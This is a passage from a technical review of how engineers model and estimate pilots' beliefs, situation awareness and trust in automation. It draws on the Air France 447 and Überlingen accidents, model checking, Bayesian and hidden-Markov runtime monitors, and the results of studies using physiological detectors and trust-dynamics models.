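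The observer is stricter than the consistency axiom, which forbids only believing both a statement and its opposite. The observer requires *exactly one* of the two beliefs, so it also rules out a pilot who has no opinion about stall protection. The four-step stall remains valid because its pilot always has exactly one of the beliefs. The strictness would matter if engineers used the observer to show that a repaired design is safe, because the search would miss every stall that involves an undecided pilot. Changing the condition to "not both" would fix this.

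The analysts also wrote the dangerous reaction into the "whoops" rule, so the search could only find when that reaction leads to a stall. Alves and colleagues present the model as a feasibility test and consider the approach too preliminary to recommend or reject. They would replace the rule with an explicit mental model of how to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

### Timing and beliefs in the Überlingen collision

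SAL can show that a sequence of events is possible, but this model contains no durations, and in some accidents a few seconds decide the outcome. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller had told the Tupolev to descend. Just afterward, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

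In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues modelled the accident in Brahms, a simulation language in which people and devices act on beliefs that can differ from the facts. Their model includes the crews, the controllers, the radar displays, the telephones and the layout of the control centre. A belief can be a general preference, such as that TCAS should overrule the controller, and analysts can change it to create a new scenario.

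Brahms can also attach probabilities to changes of belief so that, for example, a pilot updates a belief in only 70 percent of cases. The Überlingen model doesn't use this feature. Its runs differ because activities vary in length, some by two seconds and others by a few hundred.

In ten simulated runs, the aircraft collided twice, with a collision defined as less than 100 feet of vertical separation. Both times, the Tupolev's crew disconnected the autopilot to descend at the moment TCAS issued its instructions. In two other runs, the Tupolev began its descent four or five seconds after the instructions, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other. In two more, the controller intervened about ten seconds after TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, so the aircraft passed more than 600 feet apart. Rungta and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the real crew would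 have done without the controller's instruction.

The team then modified the simulator to work through the possible durations systematically, which is a form of model checking. Because one run took about 15 minutes, they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration of each activity. The search found the order of events in the real accident, which the ten simulations had missed. In that sequence, the controller finishes handing over a third aircraft before the first TCAS warning, and the collision still happens.

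About a third of the runs in this search ended in a collision. That figure isn't the probability of a collision, because the three durations are not equally likely and the scenario recreates the conditions of that night. As future work, Rungta and colleagues suggest exporting the runs to a probabilistic model checker and adding probabilities for human and technical errors.

### Degrees of belief

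In Brahms, the modeller has to supply any probabilities. Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*, instead derive a degree of belief from the possible states of the system. Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2015), in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, extended their work into a temporal logic called COGWED. In its basic version, the pilot's degree of belief in p is

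(number of states that look the same to the pilot and in which p is true) / (number of states that look the same to the pilot)

At step 2 of the Ice run, two states look the same to the pilot. Stall protection is on in only one of them, so the pilot's degree of belief that it is on is 1/2.

The count always includes the current state, because that state looks the same as itself. A degree of 1 therefore implies that p is true, and is equivalent to knowledge. For the same reason, the degree of belief in a true statement is never 0. COGWED can describe a pilot whose display makes the truth look unlikely, but not one who is certain of something false.

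The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Splitting turbulence into light, moderate and severe would raise the degree of belief in stall protection from 1/2 to 3/4, even though the aircraft and the pilot would be the same. Chen and colleagues use the principle of indifference to justify counting all states equally. This principle assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no information to favour any of them.

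A second version uses known failure rates. Suppose a machine breaks down with a probability of 0.1 at each step, never recovers, and looks the same whether or not it works. In the long run it is certain to be broken, but the user doesn't know how long it has been running. Chen and colleagues therefore average over all possible running times, with a factor β between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight the later steps get. The degree of belief that the machine is broken is then

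0.1β / (1 − 0.9β)

This gives 9 percent for a β of 0.5 and 47 percent for a β of 0.9. The modeller has to choose β for each application.

For Flight 447, Chen and colleagues used the counting version, on the assumption that the pilots don't know the failure rates. They adapted a NASA simulation in which sensors can fail and the pilot sees only the measured temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude and attitude, along with the autopilot's status and the stall warning. With each quantity divided into a few ranges, about 160,000 states were reachable. They then searched for states that satisfy

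the aircraft is stalled, and the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5 percent

The program found 25 such states in under eight seconds. In five of them the degree was below 1.5 percent, so at least 67 states looked the same to the pilot. In these five, the Pitot tubes are frozen, the nose is up, and the speed is so low that the stall warning is silent. Lowering the nose sets the warning off again, as it did on the real flight.

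Chen and colleagues suggest adding a light that shows when low speed has silenced the warning. Fewer states would then look alike to the pilot, which would raise the degree of belief in a stall. They stress that they did not intend to model the accident accurately.

The percentages describe the display rather than anyone's actual opinion. The modelled pilot also judges only by the current readings, with no memory of earlier ones. The model therefore leaves out the long warning before the silence on Flight 447, which gave the flying pilot evidence of a stall.

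More recent work has moved towards stored beliefs. In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) use the belief bases of a group's members to compute how strongly the group believes something.

### Use in flight

All of these analyses took place offline, and none of the methods has run as a monitor on a live system. Wang and Pinto found very little work on the knowledge and beliefs of operators and only a few tools that support it. The approaches differ in what they would offer a monitor:

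| Approach | What it can express | What people have to supply | How a monitor could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreted systems | What the display allows the pilot to know | All possible runs and what the pilot sees in each | Track the states compatible with the display |
| Lists of conclusions (Moses and Shamo) | Conclusions that the operator draws or misses, true or false | Every rule the operator applies | Look up the list for the current display |
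| Belief variables (Alves and colleagues) | False and outdated beliefs, and the actions they cause | Rules for how beliefs change and what the pilot does | Track the combinations of beliefs that are still possible |
| Brahms (Rungta and colleagues) | Beliefs, communication and the timing of work | A detailed model of people, equipment and durations | Use results computed before the flight |
| COGWED (Chen and colleagues) | How well the display supports a statement | The system model and its division into states, or failure rates and β | Look up degrees computed before the flight |

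The Überlingen model is too slow to run in flight, since one run takes 15 minutes and TCAS issues its instructions about 35 seconds before a predicted collision. Looking up a degree of belief among 160,000 states would be quick. However, a monitor for "the aircraft is stalled and the pilot has little reason to believe it" must be able to detect the stall. On Flight 447, a monitor that relied on the same filtered data as the stall warning would have missed the stall when the warning was silent.

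Belief variables pose a different problem, because a monitor may be unable to infer a belief until the pilot acts on it. After the Pitot tubes block, a monitor that runs the model of Alves and colleagues has to allow for a pilot who believes in the protection and for one who doesn't. It can tell which only when the pilot pulls the stick, because the "whoops" rule is the only rule that moves the stick, and by then the modelled aircraft is one step from a stall.

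For AZA545, a model with belief variables would leave open whether either pilot has noticed the new mode. This is less definite than the result from an interpreted system, in which both pilots know the new mode, but it is correct for both flights.

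## Estimating the operator's state from observations

A model with belief variables can list what the pilot of AZA545 might believe, but it does not show which possibility is likely. To narrow the list, a monitor needs evidence about the pilot and a way to weigh it.

### What a system can record about its operator

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes what drones in an emergency response system could record about the people who supervise them, including screen entries, hand controller commands, speech and response times. Extra hardware can add eye movements and brain activity. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) have already recorded the brain activity of 22 pilots in flight with six dry electrodes (*Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions*).

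Each kind of signal suggests something about the pilot, but each also has other explanations:

| Signal | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A control input that suits the old mode | The pilot missed the mode change | Habit, or a reason that left no data |
| No acknowledgement of an alert | The pilot missed the alert | The pilot is busy on the radio |
| A slow reaction | The pilot's attention was elsewhere | The pilot checked the instruments before acting |
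| A glance at the mode label | The pilot read it | The pilot was thinking about something else |
| A rise in skin conductance | Stress or a high workload | Physical effort, heat or a new situation |

A monitor therefore has to take into account how often each signal occurs under each explanation.

### Updating the estimate

Suppose on another flight the autopilot sounds an alert when it changes from capture mode to rate mode, and the pilot is supposed to acknowledge the alert. The figures here are invented. One pilot in five misses such a change, so the monitor starts with a probability of 0.2 that this pilot missed it. Of the pilots who miss the change, 90 percent don't acknowledge the alert, and the rest acknowledge it out of habit. Of those who notice the change, 20 percent don't acknowledge the alert because they are busy.

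The controller then clears the flight to a lower level. The pilot selects that level and does nothing else, which would be enough in capture mode but has no effect in rate mode. Sixty percent of pilots who missed the change would do this, compared with 5 percent of those who noticed it.

Bayes' rule combines these figures:

P(missed | observation) = P(observation | missed) · P(missed) / P(observation)

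The denominator is the total probability of the observation, whether or not the pilot missed the change.

| Stage | Missed | Noticed | Monitor's estimate that the pilot missed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Silence after the alert | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.53 |
| Input that suits the old mode | 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 | 0.108 / 0.116 = 0.93 |

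The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is from a pilot who missed the change than from one who noticed it. Silence is 4.5 times as likely, and the input is 12 times as likely. Silence becomes stronger evidence as time passes. Two seconds after the alert, perhaps 80 percent of pilots who noticed the change have yet to answer, compared with 95 percent of those who missed it, so silence raises the estimated probability that the pilot missed the change only from 20 to 23 percent.

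The same rule can distinguish the two original flights of AZA545, for which the machine trace alone gave a 10 percent probability of a missed change. Suppose an eye tracker records a glance at the label from 95 percent of the pilots who noticed the change and from 30 percent of those who didn't. The estimate then falls to 3 percent if the tracker records a glance and rises to 61 percent if it doesn't.

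Multiplying the evidence in this way assumes that the observations are *conditionally independent*. Among pilots who noticed the change, those who stay silent must be no more likely than the others to make the old input, and the same must hold among pilots who missed it. Overload could easily break this assumption, because a busy pilot may both ignore the alert and fall back on habit. If 20 percent of the silent pilots who noticed the change make the old input, the final estimate falls from 93 percent to 77 percent. The rate among all pilots who noticed the change can still be 5 percent, so an engineer who measured each signal separately would overlook the problem.

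### Hidden states that change

A pilot who missed the label may read it ten seconds later. A *hidden Markov model* allows for such changes. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define it by a set of hidden states, the probability of starting in each, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor updates its estimate at every step:

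new estimate of s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) · Σₛ P(s → s′) · old estimate of s

The sum first updates the old estimate for the time that has passed, and the first factor then adjusts it for the new observation. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If 30 percent of the pilots who missed the change become aware of it between the alert and the input, the estimate falls from 53 to 37 percent before the input, which then raises it to 88 percent.

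The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Under this assumption, a pilot who has overlooked a label for a minute is as likely to notice it in the next second as one who has just overlooked it. This is doubtful for people, although a designer can add states such as "missed it long ago" to account for elapsed time.

Skurka and colleagues also warn against a monitor that keeps only the most likely state. After the silence in the example, it would treat the pilot as having missed the change and discard the 47 percent chance that the pilot noticed.

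When engineers know the starting and transition probabilities only roughly, one method replaces them with intervals and reports the highest risk compatible with those intervals. In the example, if the initial chance of a missed change is between 10 and 30 percent, the final estimate is between 86 and 96 percent, and a cautious monitor would use 96 percent.

The method was tested on simulated benchmarks, including one in which an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway. In a benchmark with two robots, a monitor based on an ordinary learned model underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces. The interval version almost always overestimated it, which is the safer mistake. On the largest landing benchmark that yielded results, none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal one.

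These models learn from simulated runs in which the hidden states are known. Engineers can read a simulated vehicle's position from the software, but to find out what a real pilot noticed, they need another method, such as pausing a simulator and asking the pilot.

### The monitor's uncertainty and the pilot's

The estimates so far treat the pilot's belief as either right or wrong. A pilot can also be unsure. Let Prₘ be the monitor's estimate and Prₚ the pilot's own degree of belief. A specification can then contain both:

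always ((handover and rate mode) → Prₘ(Prₚ(rate mode) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.95)

Whenever a handover happens in rate mode, the monitor must estimate at least a 95 percent probability that the pilot is at least 90 percent sure of the mode.

Averaging the two numbers would lose information. In one case, the monitor assigns equal probability to the pilot being certain of rate mode and being certain of capture mode. In another, it assigns a probability of 100 percent to the pilot considering both modes equally likely. The average belief in rate mode is 50 percent in both cases, but the first pilot has an even chance of being certain of the wrong mode, while the second knows that the mode needs checking.

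The monitor's information about the world can be wrong as well. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot follows a person through a house where someone has moved most of the objects. The robot keeps one map of where the objects are and another of where the person thinks they are. When it sees the person, it works out their probable route since the last sighting and which objects they could have seen on the way. It then copies the positions of those objects from the first map to the second.

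Kolb and colleagues measure three distances: between the robot's first map and the real house, between the person's beliefs and the real house, and between the person's beliefs and the robot's second map, which estimates those beliefs. Errors in the first map can cause errors in the second, because the robot uses the first to fill in the second. Likewise, an avionics monitor with a faulty altitude reading would misjudge what the pilot can read from a correct instrument.

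The team ran the program on a real robot but measured the errors only in simulation, where the simulator could supply the simulated person's perceptions. The program also assumes that people register every object in their field of view, so it would count a pilot who faces the label as having read it.

### Specifications with probabilities and noisy traces

A *probabilistic temporal specification* sets a limit on the probability of a temporal formula, for example:

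Prₘ(the pilot has looked away for the last three seconds) < 0.2

Separate estimates for each second aren't enough to check this specification. Suppose the probability that the pilot looked away is 0.5 in each of the three seconds. The probability that the pilot looked away for all three is 0.125 if the pilot's gaze is independent from one second to the next, which satisfies the specification, but 0.5 if the pilot looked away either the whole time or not at all, which violates it. The monitor therefore has to keep a probability for every combination of the pilot's current state and the number of seconds spent looking away so far.

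Stoller and colleagues used this kind of calculation in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes it as one of the oldest papers on monitoring with incomplete observations. Monitoring slows a program down, so they recorded only some of its events and used a hidden Markov model to fill the gaps, which gave the probability that the whole run satisfied the specification. An eye tracker leaves similar gaps when the pilot turns away, and the monitor can carry its estimate forward through them.

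Skurka and colleagues use the monitor's estimate of the operator's state to predict violations. They calculate the probability of a violation within a set number of steps from each hidden state, then average these probabilities, weighted by the estimated probability of each state. Suppose 80 percent of pilots who missed the mode change would descend through the assigned level, compared with 1 percent of those who noticed it. After the silence and the old input, the risk is about 75 percent.

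Ferguson and colleagues treat noise without probabilities. Their logic has a theorem about conditions that must hold at k or more moments: if up to l entries in the trace may be corrupt, the monitor must observe the condition at least k + l times to guarantee that the requirement is met.

For instance, a designer might require the pilot's gaze to rest on the label in at least three eye-tracker samples, when at most two samples can be wrong. The pilot must have met the requirement if the tracker records five or more samples on the label, and can't have met it if the tracker records zero. A count from one to four is inconclusive. Ferguson and colleagues point out that existing monitors can check the adjusted formula, since it uses only ordinary temporal operators.

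The theorem applies only if there is a firm upper limit on the number of errors. An eye tracker's specifications are more likely to give an error rate, which must be handled with probabilities.

### How well detectors work

Published accuracies are often high. The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* cites a detector that used heart and breathing signals from simulated combat flights to distinguish high from low stress in 32 pilots, with 95.56 percent accuracy. But the review treats such results as proofs of concept, because samples are small, data from the same person may appear in both the training and test sets, and signals are noisier in real flight than in a simulator.

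*Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the testing method matters. Thirty-five pilots wore a chest strap and a wristband that recorded heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature while they flew a Cessna 172 with an instructor. After a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, they rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10. The detector had to classify each rating as higher or lower than expected for that pilot and manoeuvre.

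The table gives the best macro F1 scores. Macro F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and averages the result over the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both answers were equally common.

| Data used for testing | Stress | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Other time windows from the same pilots, often from the same manoeuvre | 0.85 | 0.79 |
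| Pilots the detector had never seen | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| A new manoeuvre by a pilot it had seen | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The high scores come from overlapping 30-second windows, so a detector trained on one window can recognise the pilot and manoeuvre in the next without having learned anything general about stress. Accuracy for an unseen pilot was about 60 percent. The last row is less reliable, because each pilot flew only four manoeuvres. Xu and colleagues did the analysis after the flights, and their method adjusts each signal using the whole recording, which a live monitor would not have.

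Training on one person's data might help, since bodies react differently. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a single driver recorded on 26 real-road trips, supervising a car that could steer and control its own speed. From wristband data, a program tried to identify which of four kinds of situation the driver was in, such as resting in the parked car or reacting to a sudden noise. It was right 50 percent of the time when trained on other drivers and 60 percent when trained only on this driver's other trips, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. However, the labels describe the situation, not the driver's mind. The wristband also measured arm movement, so the program may partly have recognised how the driver's hand moved. The data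 were analysed after the drives rather than during them.

*Situation awareness* is closer than stress or workload to what a handover monitor needs to estimate. It consists of perceiving the important elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. For the pilot of AZA545, this means seeing the new label, understanding that rate mode doesn't level off, and expecting the aircraft to pass through flight level 120.

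Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to predict all three levels of awareness. Thirty-one people, seven of them with experience flying aircraft, performed simulated piloting tasks while sensors recorded their brain activity, blood flow in the brain, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation stopped and the screen went blank 12 times. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level.

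The researchers then predicted the scores from the sensor data. They report Q², the share of variation in unseen data that the model predicts. A value of 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

| Level of awareness | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total score | 0.36 |

The signals therefore contained some information about overall awareness, but almost none about whether people understood what they saw. Some of the unexplained variation comes from the test itself, since someone who guesses all six questions about one level gets three right on average. The analysis was not done in real time, and it produced a score for the whole situation, whereas the handover on AZA545 depends on one particular fact.

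Other detectors have narrower targets, such as *attentional tunnelling*, in which a person concentrates so much on one source of information that they miss the others. *Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator–Automation Interactions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Régis, Dehais and colleagues provoked this state and recorded eye movements and physiological signals from 23 people. They trained a classifier on 18 of them and reported that it also worked on four others. Four people are too few to establish an error rate, because a detector that is wrong about half of all people would still be right about all four one time in sixteen.

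*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng et al., 2026) compares programs that predict how quickly a driver will react when taking over from an automated car. The programs used eye movements from the five seconds before each takeover in a simulator. Only 108 of the 168 trials were valid. Researchers can leave out invalid trials, but a monitor on the road has to work with whatever data it gets.

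Some detectors work without body sensors. A hidden Markov model in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) uses only data that a control room already logs, such as alarms, opened procedures and manual switching. It predicted with 95.8 percent accuracy which participants would fail in one simulated scenario, a flood of alarms. Such a warning can be useful, but it doesn't indicate what the operator has misunderstood.

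### When most alarms are false

Even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms if unsafe handovers are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of unsafe handovers and correctly passes 95 percent of safe ones, and that one handover in 1,000 is unsafe. In 100,000 handovers:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handovers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe handovers | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

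Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2 percent, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to raise no alarm in about 99.9 percent of safe handovers.

This is Bayes' rule again, with a starting probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2. If the same detector ran only after mode changes that one pilot in five misses, about 83 percent of its alarms about missed changes would be true. Engineers can therefore make the alarms much more reliable by using the machine trace to select the risky moments before they consult data about the pilot.

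Even then, a weak detector adds little. If a wristband were right 60 percent of the time, both for pilots who missed a mode change and for pilots who noticed it, its alarm would raise the estimated probability of a missed change from 20 to 27 percent. The silence after the alert, which costs nothing to record, raised it to 53 percent.

### Different beliefs, the same behaviour

More data doesn't help distinguish between two beliefs the operator might hold if each observation is equally likely under both. Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same factor each time, so their ratio never changes.

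The flying pilot's inputs on Air France 447 were consistent with several beliefs, such as that the aircraft was flying too fast or that it could not stall, and the BEA could not decide between them. A monitor would have faced the same difficulty within seconds.

In related work on robots, Sankaranarayanan's *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems* infers where a robot intends to go from its past movements, using a finite list of possible goals that may change over time. This predicts the robot's path much better than extending its past motion. But when two goals lie in the same direction, the monitor can't tell from the robot's movements which one it is heading for until the paths separate. With a pilot, that may not happen until the aircraft fails to level off.

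The monitor can sometimes use what the operator's possible beliefs have in common. The BEA's explanations for Flight 447 all imply that the pilot didn't recognise the stall, so a specification about that failure could reach a high probability even if the reason for it remained unknown.

The list of possible states must also be complete, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed states. If the only states are "missed the mode change" and "noticed the mode change", an unconscious pilot's silence counts as evidence that the pilot missed it.

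### Measurable states or folk concepts

All of these methods assume there is a hidden state to estimate. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel questioned this in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). Their main example was *complacency*, the tendency to check automation too little because it usually works. They argued that people who use such terms are replacing one label with another instead of breaking a problem down into things researchers can measure. An investigator may explain a missed warning by complacency when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. This explanation can't be tested, because no evidence could show it to be wrong. They also objected that people apply these terms to situations they weren't meant for.

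In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust against criticism. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers measured these states through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. They also argued that the states are distinct from performance. A pilot can be well aware of the situation and still fly badly, or be poorly aware of it and fly well by luck, so a claim about awareness can turn out to be false.

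Wang and Pinto accept that these states are controversial and hard to define or measure directly, but consider them useful from an engineering standpoint for designing and checking systems.

The experiment by Smith and colleagues partly supports the reply. Its questions had correct answers, and the scores didn't depend on how well participants performed the tasks, so the researchers avoided the circular explanation. But predicting comprehension scores from physiological signals was no more accurate than using the average score. A monitor built on those signals could therefore report a comprehension score that doesn't measure the operator's comprehension.

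The objection is strongest against broad terms. "The pilot has lost situation awareness" doesn't specify what the pilot is missing. An experimenter can check a narrower claim, such as "the pilot believes that capture mode is active", by pausing a simulator and asking the pilot. Complacency is harder to identify because it requires a standard for how often a careful pilot would check a reliable system. Judging whether a pilot trusts a system too much also requires a standard, and researchers have measured trust in several ways that don't always agree.

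## How trust in automation forms and how it is measured

A pilot's trust is usually judged against what the automation can actually do. But trust is an attitude, and it is only one of several things that influence whether the pilot relies on the automation.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour such as reliance. Workload and self-confidence also affect the intention, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot and intends to use it may still not have time to engage it. Sensors record mostly behaviour, so an estimate of trust has to account for the other influences on behaviour.

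### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the automation's capability. Overtrust can lead to *misuse*, in which people rely on automation that can't do the task. Distrust can lead to *disuse*, in which they reject automation that can. The descent of AZA545 allows four combinations:

| | Capture mode: the autopilot will level off | Rate mode: the autopilot will not level off |
|---|---|---|
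| The pilot trusts it to level off | The pilot leaves it alone and has time for other tasks | Misuse: the aircraft descends through its assigned level |
| The pilot doesn't trust it to level off | Disuse: the pilot levels off by hand and has less time for other tasks | The pilot levels off by hand, as the situation requires |

High trust is useful in capture mode and dangerous in rate mode. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) similarly sorts the decisions of remote ship operators into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

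Trust can match capability on average and still be wrong in a particular case. If capture mode is active on nine descents out of ten and the pilot is always 90 percent sure the autopilot will level off, the pilot's trust matches capability on average but is far too high on the descent when capture mode is inactive. Lee and See therefore also ask how *specific* trust is, meaning whether it differs between functions and modes and follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

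*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which trust is appropriate only if the automation's trustworthiness causes it. A pilot who trusts every autopilot in every mode doesn't meet this standard, even if their trust in capture mode happens to be correct. Researchers test for this by changing how reliable the automation is and measuring whether people's reliance changes too, but nobody can run that test on an airliner in service.

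### Trust and mental models

Trust can go wrong because the operator misunderstands the automation. Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie of NASA's Langley Research Center focus on this problem in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. They are mainly concerned with people who supervise aircraft from the ground.

They start from three kinds of information that Lee and See had identified as the basis of trust, and treat each as part of the operator's mental model:

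- *Performance* is what the automation does and has done. The pilot of AZA545 may have seen the autopilot level off hundreds of times.
- *Process* is how it works. Only capture mode leads to a level-off.
- *Purpose* is why the designers built it. They might have intended rate mode for controlling the speed of a descent, not for stopping at an altitude.

A pilot whose trust rests on past performance alone may trust the autopilot equally in both modes. Chancey and colleagues propose that trust becomes better calibrated as the operator's mental model comes closer to the designer's. To compare the two models, they suggest Pathfinder, a statistical technique that represents each person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. A score from 0 to 1 measures how much the links in two networks overlap.

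This account does not cover the pilot of AZA545 who missed the label. That pilot's trust is wrong even though their mental model matches the designer's. The designer's model can also be incomplete, and a pilot who shares it will then trust the automation in situations the designer overlooked.

Chancey and colleagues also propose *adaptive trust calibration*, in which the automation tries to correct the operator's trust during use:

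1. The system collects data on the operator's state, such as fatigue and workload, and on how well the operator and the automation perform together.
2. From these data, the operator's control actions and possibly eye movements, it estimates the operator's mental model.
3. It looks for errors in the estimated model that would lead to too much or too little trust.
4. It changes the display, alerts the operator or prepares training on the point that the operator seems to misunderstand.

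This would be a runtime monitor that also responds to what it detects, but it has only been proposed. Chancey and colleagues want extensive testing before anyone uses it in a cockpit or ground control station, because a system that misjudges the operator could make trust worse. They suggest that air taxi passenger displays could use it without a risk to safety.

### How faults erode trust

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from simulated pasteurisation plants, where people could control the process by hand or leave parts of it to automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with these simulations. Faults lowered trust gradually over several trials. A model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used three automatic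 controllers.

People compare the automation with themselves, so their self-confidence affects whether they use it. Of two pilots who trust an autopilot equally, the one with more confidence in their own flying is more likely to fly by hand.

In 1996, Muir and Moray reported that operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less. According to Wang and Pinto, these experiments also showed that temporary errors could erode trust even when they had no lasting effect on the plant. Lee and See describe several other patterns from this period:

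- A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one.
- Trust could recover during a permanent fault once operators understood it and learned to work around it.
- A fault in one controller didn't reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.
- Below some level of reliability, trust dropped quickly. Estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the system.

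Trust did not always recover fully after the automation improved. One reason may be that operators who have switched to manual control can't see how well the automatic controller would perform.

Muir and Moray's conclusion that trust begins with faith in the machine, and only later depends on its dependability and predictability, did not hold in a later replication. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*. The 1992 experiments still support the link between trust and use.

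### An equation for trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned three findings from earlier experiments into an equation. Present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect it more than successes, and it settles down with experience. Their model describes trust by a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, act as running scores for good and bad experiences. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

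trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount s to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount f to β. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with an s of 20 and an f of 50. With invented starting values of 80 and 20, trust develops as follows:

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 0.800 |
| Success | 100 | 20 | 0.833 |
| Failure | 100 | 70 | 0.588 |
| Success | 120 | 70 | 0.632 |
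| Success | 140 | 70 | 0.667 |

After the failure, trust needs nine successes in a row to return to 0.800 and 13 to rise above 0.833. A failure lowers trust less when someone has more experience. After 50 successes, it would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.94.

If the automation succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

For automation that works 90 percent of the time, this gives a trust rating of 0.78. That would suggest permanent distrust only if the rating meant that the person expects success 78 percent of the time, which a trust questionnaire doesn't establish.

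The model also weights old outcomes as heavily as recent ones. After 90 successes and 10 failures, it would take 28 failures in a row to bring trust below 0.5, and a real operator would surely lose trust sooner. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume constant reliability. An autopilot that changes from capture mode to rate mode violates this assumption, because it immediately loses its ability to level off.

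The model was tested on recorded data from 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones searched for threats with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 percent, and the participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's trust, the program learned typical parameters from the other 38. It then adjusted them using that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that.

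Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison disadvantaged the weaker of these, OPTIMo, because OPTIMo normally also uses data on when people intervene. Guo and Yang also don't compare their model with the simplest alternative, repeating the person's last rating. The error grew to 0.085 when people gave a rating only every 25 trials. The model fitted some participants poorly, including four who almost always reported very low trust.

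### Trust estimated during use

Between ratings, Guo and Yang's model updates its trust estimate using only the automation's successes and failures. Two pilots with the same parameters and the same history of automation performance get the same estimate, even if one has begun to take over at every opportunity.

Other models treat trust as a hidden variable and infer it partly from the person's behaviour. Guo and Yang explain that OPTIMo estimates trust from both the robot's performance and the operator's actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) takes the same approach with a robot that clears a table. Trust rose when people let the robot pick up an object and saw it succeed. It fell when the robot failed, and fell further if it had been high.

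The inference works like the Bayesian estimates of belief, with an intervention as the observation. It therefore needs to account for interventions that don't reflect low overall trust in the robot. For example, someone may trust the robot with a plastic bottle but still move a wine glass out of its reach.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, studied supervisors of simulated search robots. The robots looked for 30 survivors in an area 50 kilometres across, and the supervisor chose how widely to spread them. A narrow formation detected survivors more reliably but covered the area more slowly. The model uses one equation after good performance and another after bad performance:

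next trust = a · present trust + b · performance + constant

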